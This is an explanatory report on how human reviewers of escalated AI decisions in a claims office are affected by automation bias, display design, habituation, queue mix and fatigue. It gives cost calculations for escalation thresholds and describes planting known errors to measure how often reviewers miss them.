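A guaranteed error limit covers only the claims that the office automates. In the month counted earlier, another 300 claims went to adjusters, and the system's reading was wrong in 130 of them. How many of those errors the adjusters catch may depend on what their screens show. For Steve's claim, the office could choose among four displays:

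| Display | What the adjuster sees besides the clause and the file |
|---|---|
| Reading and score | "Covered", 0.72 |
| Score alone | 0.72, without the reading |
| Competing readings | An argument for "covered" and an argument for "not covered" |
| Deferral notice | A message that the system has left the decision to the adjuster |

### Reliance, anchoring and automation bias

Following the system is often sensible. Suppose an adjuster is right on 80% of a certain kind of claim and the system on 90%, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the system is right 69% of the time, so an adjuster who has checked the file and found nothing to settle the matter should accept the system's reading. This is justified reliance, even though it will sometimes produce a wrong decision.

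An adjuster shows automation bias when she relies on the system's answer instead of checking the claim herself. Suppose a navigation device broke on a kitchen table, and the policy covers accessories only "while in or on the car". The system fails to apply that condition and answers "covered". The adjuster would have refused the claim after reading the file, but she approves it because of the system's answer. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

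*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, whatever its source. A colleague's note saying "covered" could have the same effect as the system's reading. To distinguish anchoring from a special deference to machines, researchers have to give people the same advice from a person and from a machine.

Mosier and colleagues' definition includes two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following a wrong output, as the adjuster did with the kitchen-table claim. An *omission error* is missing something because the system did not flag it. For example, if a policyholder claims for a navigation device and a child seat but the system's summary lists only the device, the adjuster might overlook the seat.

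### Student pilots and a fallible aid

Much of the early evidence comes from flight simulators. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students steered a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

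The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all 6.

That is a false acceptance rate of about 65%. If the office's adjusters accepted wrong readings at the same rate, 85 of the 130 would pass review, and the office would end the month with 155 errors instead of the 70 it would have if they caught all 130.

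Despite these errors, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall than those without it (89 out of 100, compared with 84). On average, they thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. People can therefore follow a system too readily while underestimating its accuracy, so the office would learn little about automation bias by asking adjusters how much they trust the system.

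Steering took up much of the students' attention, which probably made matters worse. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. In *Automation bias* (2011), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed research from several fields, focusing on healthcare. They reported that decision support improved overall performance in most studies, but that people often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce.

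### Showing the reading

Adjusters know far more about insurance than the students knew about flying, but expertise protects them only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

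| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones rather than with no suggestion, so each gap combines the help from a right suggestion with the harm from a wrong one. Even so, the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

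Language models can have a similar effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. Reviewers also can't rely on their own confidence to warn them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues, who gave clinicians difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. The clinicians became more confident with the AI even when their answer changed from right to wrong. In about a third of cases, the rise in confidence was unjustified.

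### What people make of a score

A confidence score beside the AI's reading could help the adjuster decide how much weight to give it, but only if the adjuster knows how to interpret the score. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn this from experience. Each of 200 participants watched an animation of coloured dots, saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most, along with its confidence, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. After each of the 50 trials, participants found out whether they had judged correctly.

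The AI was right half the time in all four groups. Its confidence was too high in one group, too low in another and well calibrated in a third. Participants in these three groups learned quickly, and their accuracy rose from 55–62% in the first ten trials to 86–88% in the last ten. In the fourth group, the AI was *less* likely to be right when its confidence was higher. Participants' accuracy there reached only 69%, and 44% of them failed to get above 60% in the last 20 trials.

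Li and Steyvers modelled what participants were doing with this formula:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence, v is the participant's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, b is baseline trust, and w is how strongly the participant responds to changes in confidence. After each trial, the model adjusts b and w in proportion to the error in v. The formula has the same form as Platt scaling, so the participants were in effect learning to correct the scores in their heads.

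At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69. A newcomer with those values would treat Steve's 0.72 as about 0.78, whereas the office's Platt scaling lowers it to about 0.61. Adjusters are unlikely to learn to correct this difference as fast as the participants did. In the experiment, an ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time from its confidence alone. The office's scores separate right from wrong readings much less well, and an adjuster may hear about a mistake months later or not at all. If the office shows a score, it should show the Platt-scaled one.

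However, reviewers do not necessarily learn to judge their own certainty from a well-calibrated score. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with a neural network that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. During practice, one group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. A second group saw well-calibrated probabilities, usually close to 0 or 1, and a third saw only the network's yes-or-no answers.

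The participants initially tended to give extreme probabilities. Only the group that saw cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with its average calibration error (measured as a component of the Brier score) falling from 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in all three groups, with no evidence of a difference between them.

Neither experiment tested showing reviewers the score while hiding the answer. On an escalated claim, the score alone would add little, because the adjuster already knows the score fell below the threshold. A score of 0.55 might justify spending longer on the file than a score of 0.75, but it would not show which words or facts to examine.

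### Telling the reviewer that the system defers

The office could hide both the reading and the score. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. They asked 198 people whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. An AI model had deferred on all of them because it was unsure, and the researchers had chosen the set so that the model's predictions were right exactly half the time. Each person saw 20 photographs with each of four messages:

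| Message | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | About 57% |
| The model deferred, and its prediction | About 59% |

Bondi and colleagues did not measure effort, but they suggest that the deferral notice helped because people inferred that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. The predictions did more harm than good. When there was no deferral notice, showing a right prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, but showing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People who saw no message already gave the same answer as the model on 70% of the photographs it got right, compared with 45% of those it got wrong, so wrong predictions could change more answers than right ones.

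These figures suggest when a prediction is worth showing. If a share p of predictions is right, showing them raises accuracy only when

5.1p > 8.7(1 − p), or p > 0.63

The system's reading was right in 170 of the office's 300 escalated claims that month, or 57%. If adjusters reacted as these people did, showing them the readings would lower their accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points. The break-even point will differ for insurance clauses, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results will hold for other data and uses. But an office that escalates its least reliable readings has good reason to hide them from adjusters. It has less reason to do so in a random audit of all claims, where most readings are right.

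### Clinicians and "the model defers to you"

The most detailed evidence on deferral comes from medicine, where the notice had a less welcome effect. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. Each read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided which treatments to give. A patient could have any combination of three causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), and each cause called for its own treatment.

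The clinicians handled their first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see an AI's score for every condition. The other 134 saw the same scores, except that where the AI was likely to mislead them, they saw the message "the model **defers** to you" instead. To continue, they had to confirm that this message gave no opinion about the patient and that they should make their own assessment.

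The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. They hid every wrong prediction and a few right ones, to imitate an imperfect system. These are the results for the conditions where the AI was nearly always wrong:

| What clinicians saw | Treatment accuracy | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
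| A deferral notice instead | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The last two columns give the share of patients without a condition who were treated for it and the share of patients with the condition who were not. Compared with no AI, the wrong predictions made all three results significantly worse. With the deferral notice, the only statistically significant change was the rise in missed treatments, from 31% to 42%. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not significant, and Jabbour and colleagues report no test of the difference between 55% and 50%. The margins of error were wide, so how much accuracy the notice recovered is uncertain.

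The rise in missed treatments still matters for anyone designing an escalation system. Researchers usually estimate such a system's accuracy by collecting people's answers without AI, collecting the AI's answers separately, and then combining the two. This assumes that people decide deferred cases as though no AI existed. If that were true, clinicians would have missed about 31% of needed treatments after a deferral notice, but they missed 42%, even though they had confirmed that the notice was neutral.

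The claims office makes the same assumption if it measures its adjusters' accuracy on files they decide without AI and uses that figure in its threshold formula. An accuracy of 0.90 gave a threshold of 0.70. If a deferral notice lowered accuracy by seven points, as the clinicians' results suggest it might, the right threshold would be 0.83 − 0.20 = 0.63. The office should therefore measure accuracy with the display that the adjusters will use.

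Jabbour and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have assumed, despite the instructions, that a patient did not have a condition the AI left blank. Or conditions with a visible score may have come to mind more easily than those left blank. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred. Fatigue may also have contributed to the missed treatments, since everyone did the cases without AI first.

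Experience with such tools may help. Missed treatments rose with the deferral notice by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, and by 2 points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was also older and included a larger share of physicians.

Bondi and colleagues showed or hid a single prediction about each photograph, whereas the clinicians saw some of the AI's scores for a patient and not others. A claim for several items would resemble the clinicians' task. Suppose the screen shows "covered" for a child seat and a deferral notice for a navigation device. The adjuster might take the notice as a hint that the device is not covered. If adjusters wrongly refused valid items 11 percentage points more often, as the clinicians did with needed treatments, they would wrongly refuse 11 more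 of every 100 valid items, which would cost $4,400 at the $400 assumed earlier for each wrong refusal. The office could avoid a mixed display by hiding the AI's readings for every item in a claim whenever it escalates one of them.

### Public officials

These results come from students, online volunteers and clinicians. Officials who apply rules to individual people are closer to claims adjusters, and the evidence about them is less alarming in one respect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, cited in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, asked people to use a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants who believed the prediction came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert. A second experiment gave the same result.

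This rules out special deference to machines in that task, but people might still anchor on both kinds of advice and follow them too readily. In the second experiment, participants were also more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*.

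*'Just like I thought'* (2023) found that street-level bureaucrats, officials who deal directly with the public, tended to trust AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment. An office that counts how often adjusters overrule the system could mistake this tendency for careful review. For example, an adjuster who dislikes paying for portable electronics might overrule "covered" and accept "not covered" on similar claims. The office would see a reasonable number of disagreements, even though the adjuster had checked only the answers they disliked.

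### When no fact exposes a wrong reading

The student pilots could have caught every wrong instruction by looking at a gauge, and the adjuster with the kitchen-table claim could have caught the error by reading the file. No such check exists for Steve's claim, because the ten adjusters who split 7 to 3 already had all the facts. An adjuster with no firm view of the clause may accept the system's answer because it is a convenient way to settle the matter.

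Bondi and colleagues found that people agreed with the model more often when they could see its prediction. The increase was 11.6 percentage points when people were unsure of their own answer and 4.5 points when they were confident. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a report by Heudel and colleagues that automation bias is especially strong in ambiguous or rare cases, under time pressure, and where an interface encourages people to accept the default.

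By contrast, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found both omission and commission errors, but task complexity did not affect either. A complex prescription can still have a clearly correct answer, so their result bears only indirectly on ambiguity. None of these experiments gave reviewers a rule that competent readers interpret differently. They therefore don't show that ambiguous wording makes people more likely to follow the system, though that is a reasonable inference.

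Ambiguity also makes the effect harder to see. If an adjuster accepts the AI's answer of "covered" for Steve's device, nobody can point to a fact that the adjuster ignored, so the decision does not clearly count as automation bias. The effect would appear only across many adjusters. Suppose 70 of 100 adjusters say "covered" when they decide alone, and 85 of 100 say so after seeing the AI's answer. Seeing it has changed about 15 decisions, but no one can tell which ones, and each of those adjusters could defend the result.

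Such a shift would also make the office's evidence about the clause less reliable. Adjusters who had seen the AI's reading would appear to agree more than they really do, and the office might conclude that the wording was clear.

### Arguments for both sides

Showing competing readings, as Schneider and Anastasopoulos suggested for judges, might help an adjuster with an unclear clause without steering them towards one answer. For Steve's claim, the screen might show the best case for him and the best case for the insurer, so that an adjuster who had thought of only one would see the other.

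The experiments on predictions and deferral notices did not test this display. The display could still influence the adjuster if one argument came first or was better written, so the office should vary the order and leave out the system's preferred answer. The model might also invent a plausible argument for a reading that no competent adjuster would accept, making an easy claim look disputed. For the kitchen-table claim, it would be more useful to highlight "while in or on the car" and the line in the file that records where the device was.

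It is probably safest for the adjuster to read the clause and the file and record an answer with a short reason before seeing the two arguments. The screen can mention a missing fact from the start, because a note such as "the device's location is missing from the file" shows the adjuster what to find out without suggesting an answer. The adjuster could still change the answer after reading the arguments, and the office would keep both answers to check whether the changes were improvements.

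This takes longer than approving a reading. If it added $6 to the cost of each review, it would have to raise the adjusters' accuracy by four percentage points (6/150) to pay for itself, given that an error costs the office $150 on average. For a disability benefit, where a wrong refusal might cost a household $6,000, the $6 would be worth spending if it prevented one such refusal per thousand reviews.

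## How a steady flow of escalated cases changes reviewers

The experiments on what to show a reviewer measured people's reactions to individual cases, mostly over a short series. An adjuster at the claims office reviews escalated claims every working day. Over months, she may get used to approving the system's readings and check them less. Seeing mostly one kind of claim may change what she expects of the next one, and a long queue may tire her. Any of these can change the *false acceptance rate*, the share of the system's wrong readings that reviewers let stand, and therefore whether escalation is worthwhile.

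### Getting used to approving

The best long-run data come from software. AI coding agents, which write and change code with little supervision, submit their work to a project as *pull requests*. A person on the project then approves the request, asks for changes or simply comments. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests on the code-sharing site GitHub over seven months of 2025. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths:

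| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points while the number of comments fell by 22%. This comparison uses the two extremes and gives more weight to people who reviewed a lot. The average reviewer's approval rate rose by about six percentage points between the first and second halves of their reviews. Just over half the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change.

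Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review than before, while those whose rate barely moved commented about as often. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is *habituation*, in which people inspect less after many uneventful approvals. They also suspect growing backlogs, because the median time between a request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading the code.

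### Better code or weaker checks

The AI may have improved, in which case reviewers were right to trust it more. The makers of the four main coding agents all updated them during 2025, and the study has no measure of code quality, such as the number of faults found after approval.

Yu and colleagues give several reasons to think the reviewers changed. The pull requests did not get smaller, so they were probably not getting easier. Reviewers did not become more lenient in general either. Between January and June, approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 38% to 29%, while approval of AI code rose from 31% in January to 42% in July. But better AI code would produce the same contrast. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's reviews, using both the date and the number of reviews the person had done. Approval tended to rise with the number of reviews and hardly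 at all with the date. This is the best evidence that the reviewers changed, though the two influences are hard to separate because both increase together for every reviewer.

The fall in comments does not by itself show that reviewers became less careful. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, because a reviewer who reads as carefully as before would find less to comment on.

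Yu, Liu and Zhang again found the rise in approval in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (September 2026), but this follow-up used the same data and had the same lead author, so it is not an independent confirmation. They also examined whether the comments had become less informative, measuring vocabulary variety, how unpredictable the words were, the number of references to specific code, and whether the comment asked for something. None of the four measures declined consistently with experience. Reviewers were writing fewer comments, but the comments did not become vaguer or shorter, averaging 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last.

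This result counts slightly against habituation, since a reviewer who had stopped paying close attention would probably write vaguer comments. But a reviewer could also comment properly on the code they read and approve the rest unread, and none of the four measures would detect that. People's later comments did differ in content from their earlier ones by more than chance would explain, but a reviewer who had moved on to different parts of a project would show the same change.

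The claims office could face the same puzzle. Suppose its adjusters accept half of the 130 wrong readings among their 300 escalated claims and all 170 correct ones. A year later, their approval rate has risen from 78% to 85%:

| | Wrong readings in the queue | Wrong readings accepted | Correct readings accepted | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 130 | 65 | 170 | 235 (78%) |
| Later, if adjusters check less | 130 | 85 | 170 | 255 (85%) |
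| Later, if the system has improved | 90 | 45 | 210 | 255 (85%) |

The approval rate is the same in both later cases. If the adjusters are checking less, the false acceptance rate has risen from 50% to 65%, and 85 policyholders a month get a wrong decision after a review. If the system has improved, the false acceptance rate is still 50%, and 45 policyholders a month do. The office can tell which has happened only if it knows the right answers for some of the claims.

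### A queue full of one kind of case

A threshold picks out the cases where a system's confidence is low, so the mix of cases in the queue can be very different from that in the office's work as a whole. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods of deciding which cases to pass to a person. One, like the office's threshold, passes on cases where the model's highest probability is low. The other two also learn from people's past answers. In one test, about 3% of the chest X-rays used for training showed a collapsed lung. The methods passed on about 10% of all the test images, but between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

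The researchers then removed training examples of one class from other datasets. For galaxy photographs and posts that might be hate speech, the class they had made rare filled about 90% of the queue in five of six combinations of method and dataset. An insurer could see something similar when a new product becomes popular. If its system was trained on very few claims for dashboard cameras, it may escalate most of them, and nearly all may deserve the same answer.

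Pesenti and colleagues tested how such a queue affects people. They asked 226 participants to sort 150 photographs of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". All the photographs were ones that a deferral method had passed on. The participants did not find out whether their answers were right. The share of smooth galaxies depended on the group:

| Smooth galaxies in the queue | Accuracy on smooth galaxies |
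|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 62% |

People also did worst on non-smooth galaxies when that class was more common. Overall accuracy was 75% with the balanced queue and about 65% with either lopsided queue. People whose queue was 90% smooth got 86% of the few non-smooth galaxies right, but together these figures imply that they called only about 57% of their photographs smooth. They seem to have split their answers between the two classes much more evenly than the actual mix of photographs.

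This is the opposite of the best-known effect of rarity, the *prevalence effect*, in which people who search for something rare, such as a weapon in luggage, miss it more often than they would if it were common. That effect would have produced more errors on the rarer class. Pesenti and colleagues instead suggest the *test-taker's effect*, in which students who see the same correct answer many times in a row start to doubt it and change some of their answers because they expect a more even mix. In the lopsided groups, people who changed answer after a long run of identical ones were more likely to be wrong. This finding was exploratory, though, and accuracy stayed flat throughout the 150 photographs. If people were reacting to the long runs, it should have started higher and fallen as the runs continued.

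Another possible explanation is *prevalence-induced concept change*, in which people widen a category to include more borderline cases when clear ones become rare. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes an experiment in which participants began to call purplish dots blue once blue dots became rare. People who widened "non-smooth" in the same way would make their extra mistakes on smooth galaxies, as the participants in the galaxy task did.

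Feedback seems to affect which way people err. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports a large online study of skin lesion images. When disease was rare, volunteers who received feedback on their answers became more reluctant to report it. Without feedback, the effect disappeared or slightly reversed. The proportion of images showing disease in one set also influenced answers in the next. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* likewise states that low prevalence can bias people in either direction.

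Concept change is a particular concern with ambiguous rules because people can shift the boundary of a word like "accessories". Suppose 90% of the claims escalated to an adjuster should be covered. If she never hears how her decisions turn out, she may start refusing borderline claims that she would have paid in a more varied queue. If she gets prompt feedback, she may instead miss some of the few claims that the policy excludes. Either way, her answer on a claim could depend on the claims that came before it.

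### More reviews and less attention

Sending more cases to people can also make each review worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for AI agents that run commands on a computer. A guard program either allows each command or escalates it to a person, whose chance of catching a dangerous one is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 50, the reviewer catches every dangerous command up to the 50th review, 60% at the 70th, and 20% from the 90th onwards. Turan applied this curve to 125 example commands and varied the guard's threshold:

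| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous commands missed at that share | Dangerous commands missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Dangerous commands run without review if the guard escalates too few commands, but if it escalates too many, reviewing harmless ones wears the reviewer out before dangerous ones arrive. Safety therefore peaks when the guard escalates between 64% and 72% of commands.

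Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and says the peak follows from that assumption. If reviewers never tired, escalating everything would be safest. The figures show why the claims office needs to find out how many files an adjuster can handle in a day, but they don't provide that number.

Turan credits earlier researchers with the idea of allowing for fatigue and limited capacity when deciding which cases to pass on. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which factors in how many cases a person has already handled before sending another. The researchers tested it on simulated experts, who improved briefly as they warmed up and then declined. It also beat methods that ignore fatigue when the tests used a decline measured in real mammogram readers, whose rate of correct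 recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Sharing the work between person and machine brought little benefit when the simulated experts stayed accurate.

Real experts may not follow a standard curve. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) built a system that also learns from whether a person's recent answers were right. Their main tests used simulated experts too, but they replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled photographs. The system was more accurate than a method that ignored changes over time, by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could be chance. It gets a person's results only on the cases it sends them, so if it stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it may not detect when she has recovered.

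Tired reviewers sometimes raise more false alarms rather than approving more. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A tired adjuster might overturn the AI's correct interpretations as well as accept wrong ones.

### A trial in a benefits office

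All this evidence comes from code, images and simulations. None of the studies followed people who apply legal, benefits or insurance rules. There seem to be no public figures on how such reviewers' false acceptance rates change over months of escalated cases.

The closest field evidence is a trial with eight adjudicators who decide unemployment benefit claims in Colorado. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave them an AI tool that suggested follow-up questions for claimants and employers. The tool did not say how the rules applied, so the trial is only indirect evidence about reviewing escalated interpretations. The adjudicators used the tool in alternate weeks and produced 788 drafts on a sample of 200 past claims. Members of the agency's quality team and senior management then compared drafts without knowing which had involved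 AI.

All eight adjudicators rated the tool useful, but it brought no overall improvement. It saved an average of four seconds per draft, and the quality team had no clear preference for the drafts written with it. All eight adjudicators also said they found it important to edit the AI's questions.

That care may have been partly due to the trial. In 56% of comparisons, the quality team preferred the drafts that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the questions the agency had originally sent. It preferred the originals in only 26%. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been unusually skilled, had no backlog, or taken more care because they were in a trial. Adjusters at the claims office might likewise catch most of the wrong readings during a test lasting a few weeks, but far fewer in an ordinary month.

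### How reviewers' habits change the threshold

The earlier formula for imperfect reviewers doesn't suit an adjuster who sometimes follows the system, because she will be more accurate where the system is more accurate. Let a be the false acceptance rate, and assume for now that adjusters never overturn a correct reading. A review then saves money only through the wrong readings that the adjuster catches. With p again as the chance that the reading is correct, and e and r as the costs of an error and a review, escalation pays when

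(1 − p) × (1 − a) × e > r

With errors costing $150 and reviews $30, the highest false acceptance rate at which review still pays depends on the group of readings:

- **Right 55% of the time:** review pays if a is below about 0.56.
- **Right 75% of the time:** review pays only if a is below 0.20.
- **Right 90% of the time:** review never pays, even if adjusters catch every error.

The student pilots followed wrong instructions about 65% of the time. If adjusters accepted wrong readings at the same rate, each $30 review in the lowest group would save an average of 0.45 × 0.35 × $150 = $23.63, so reviewing even the least reliable readings would lose money.

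The totals for the panel's 1,000 claims show how quickly the best policy changes. Acting on every reading without review costs $32,250.

| False acceptance rate | Cost of reviewing the lowest 200 claims | Cost of reviewing the lowest 500 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $24,750 | $22,500 |
| 20% | $27,450 | $27,450 |
| 40% | $30,150 | $32,400 |
| 65% | $33,525 | $38,588 |

Each row uses the same false acceptance rate for 200 reviews as for 500, but the rate is unlikely to stay the same if adjusters tire. Suppose they accept 10% of wrong readings when they review 200 claims, for a total cost of $26,100. Reviewing the 300 claims in the middle group as well lowers the total cost only if the rate stays below about 15% across all 500. If the extra work raises the rate to 40%, the office spends another $9,000 on reviews and cuts errors from 134 to 116, so it spends $500 to avoid each $150 error. If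 the rate rises above about 51%, the office ends up with more errors than with 200 reviews, as in Turan's model.

The threshold determines how much work the reviewers have, so the office can't settle it before measuring how they perform. It should measure their false acceptance rate at the workload it plans to give them, recalculate the threshold, and repeat both steps if the number of escalated claims changes much.

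Adjusters who overturn correct readings reduce the value of review further. If they caught every wrong reading in the middle group but also overturned 7% of the correct ones, each review would save $29.63 on average, slightly less than it costs. Accuracy on smooth galaxies was ten points lower in the queue full of them than in the balanced one. A change of that size among adjusters would be enough to make reviewing the middle group cost more than it saves.

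### Why easy cases can make unchecked approval rational

After an embarrassing mistake, a manager might raise the threshold so that people see more claims. Suppose the queue starts with the 200 lowest-scoring claims, 90 of which have wrong readings. The manager adds 300 easy claims on which the system is right 98% of the time, so only 6 of those readings are wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a proper check costs $30 and catches every error, while approving a reading unread costs nothing:

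| What the adjusters do | Cost of checking | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 500 claims | $15,000 | 0 | $15,000 |
| Approve all 500 unread | $0 | 96 | $14,400 |
| Check only the 200 hard claims | $6,000 | 6 | $6,900 |

Checking only the hard claims is by far the cheapest policy, but it works only if adjusters can tell which claims are hard before they read the files. If they can't, they have to judge each claim by the average for the queue. Before the manager added the easy claims, approving a reading without checking it had an expected loss of $67.50, so a $30 check was worthwhile. In the mixed queue, only 96 of 500 readings are wrong, and the expected loss is $28.80. Approving everything unchecked is now slightly cheaper than checking everything, but it lets through the 90 wrong readings that the adjusters used to catch.

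An adjuster who stops checking at that point may have noticed that the system is nearly always right and made a reasonable choice given the costs, so she is not necessarily careless or biased. She probably has an incentive to stop even sooner, because she has a pile of files to finish and the insurer or the policyholder bears the $150 loss.

Hiding the system's reading until the adjuster has recorded an answer prevents her from approving it unread, but she can still skim the file and guess. The office would also still be paying $9,000 for people to review 300 easy claims and find six mistakes.

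## Checking that human review still catches errors

A claims office that wants to know whether its adjusters are still checking will probably look first at the *override rate*, the share of escalated readings that they overturn. Its software already records the figure, but this is only the approval rate subtracted from 100%, and it has the same weakness. Each row below describes 100 escalated claims with an override rate of 20%:

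| | Wrong readings | Wrong readings overturned | Correct readings overturned | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful adjusters | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker system, inattentive adjusters | 45 | 20 | 0 | 25 |
| Weaker system, adjusters who overturn one reading in five at random | 45 | 9 | 11 | 47 |

An override rate of 2% is just as hard to interpret, because the system may be nearly always right or the adjusters may approve almost everything. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of AI to build and test software, recommends comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. This comparison exposes an adjuster who never overrules a system known to make mistakes, but it would not distinguish between the last two rows. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high override rate doesn't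 prove good oversight either, so it recommends reading individual cases as well.

Reviewers' own confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught an error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI coding agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The participants failed to fix 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some extra checking on 65 of the 71 tasks, so whether they checked at all was also a poor guide. Time spent was a better one. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time may have gone on the repair.

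### Planting known errors

The most direct test is to mix readings known to be wrong into the ordinary escalated claims and count how many the adjusters accept. Airports do this with *threat image projection*, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the scan of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for people who review AI agents' work, and notes that US clinical laboratories must also process samples whose results are known to the tester but not to the laboratory.

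There is good evidence that such tests reflect performance on real cases. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners' results on these images predicted how well they detected real prohibited items that people tried to carry through the checkpoint.

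Suppose the claims office plants 60 wrong readings, with scores typical of its lowest-scoring group, and the adjusters accept 33 of them. The false acceptance rate is 33/60 = 55%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 60) = 0.126

The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 68%. The break-even formula gave 56% for this group, so the office cannot yet tell whether its review pays. The number of further tests it needs depends on where the rate settles:

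| False acceptance rate over all the tests | Planted errors needed in total | Still to plant |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 86 | 26 |
| 50% | 312 | 252 |
| 55% | About 30,800 | About 30,700 |

The last row is not worth pursuing. If adjusters accept 55% of wrong readings, a $30 review prevents $30.38 in errors on average (0.45 × 0.45 × $150), so the office would lose almost nothing by choosing wrongly. A margin of five percentage points is a more sensible aim, and takes about 320 more planted errors and $9,600 in review time. The office should not wait for that result before acting, because adjusters who accept about half of wrong readings need better working conditions or a better procedure, whether their rate is above or below 56%.

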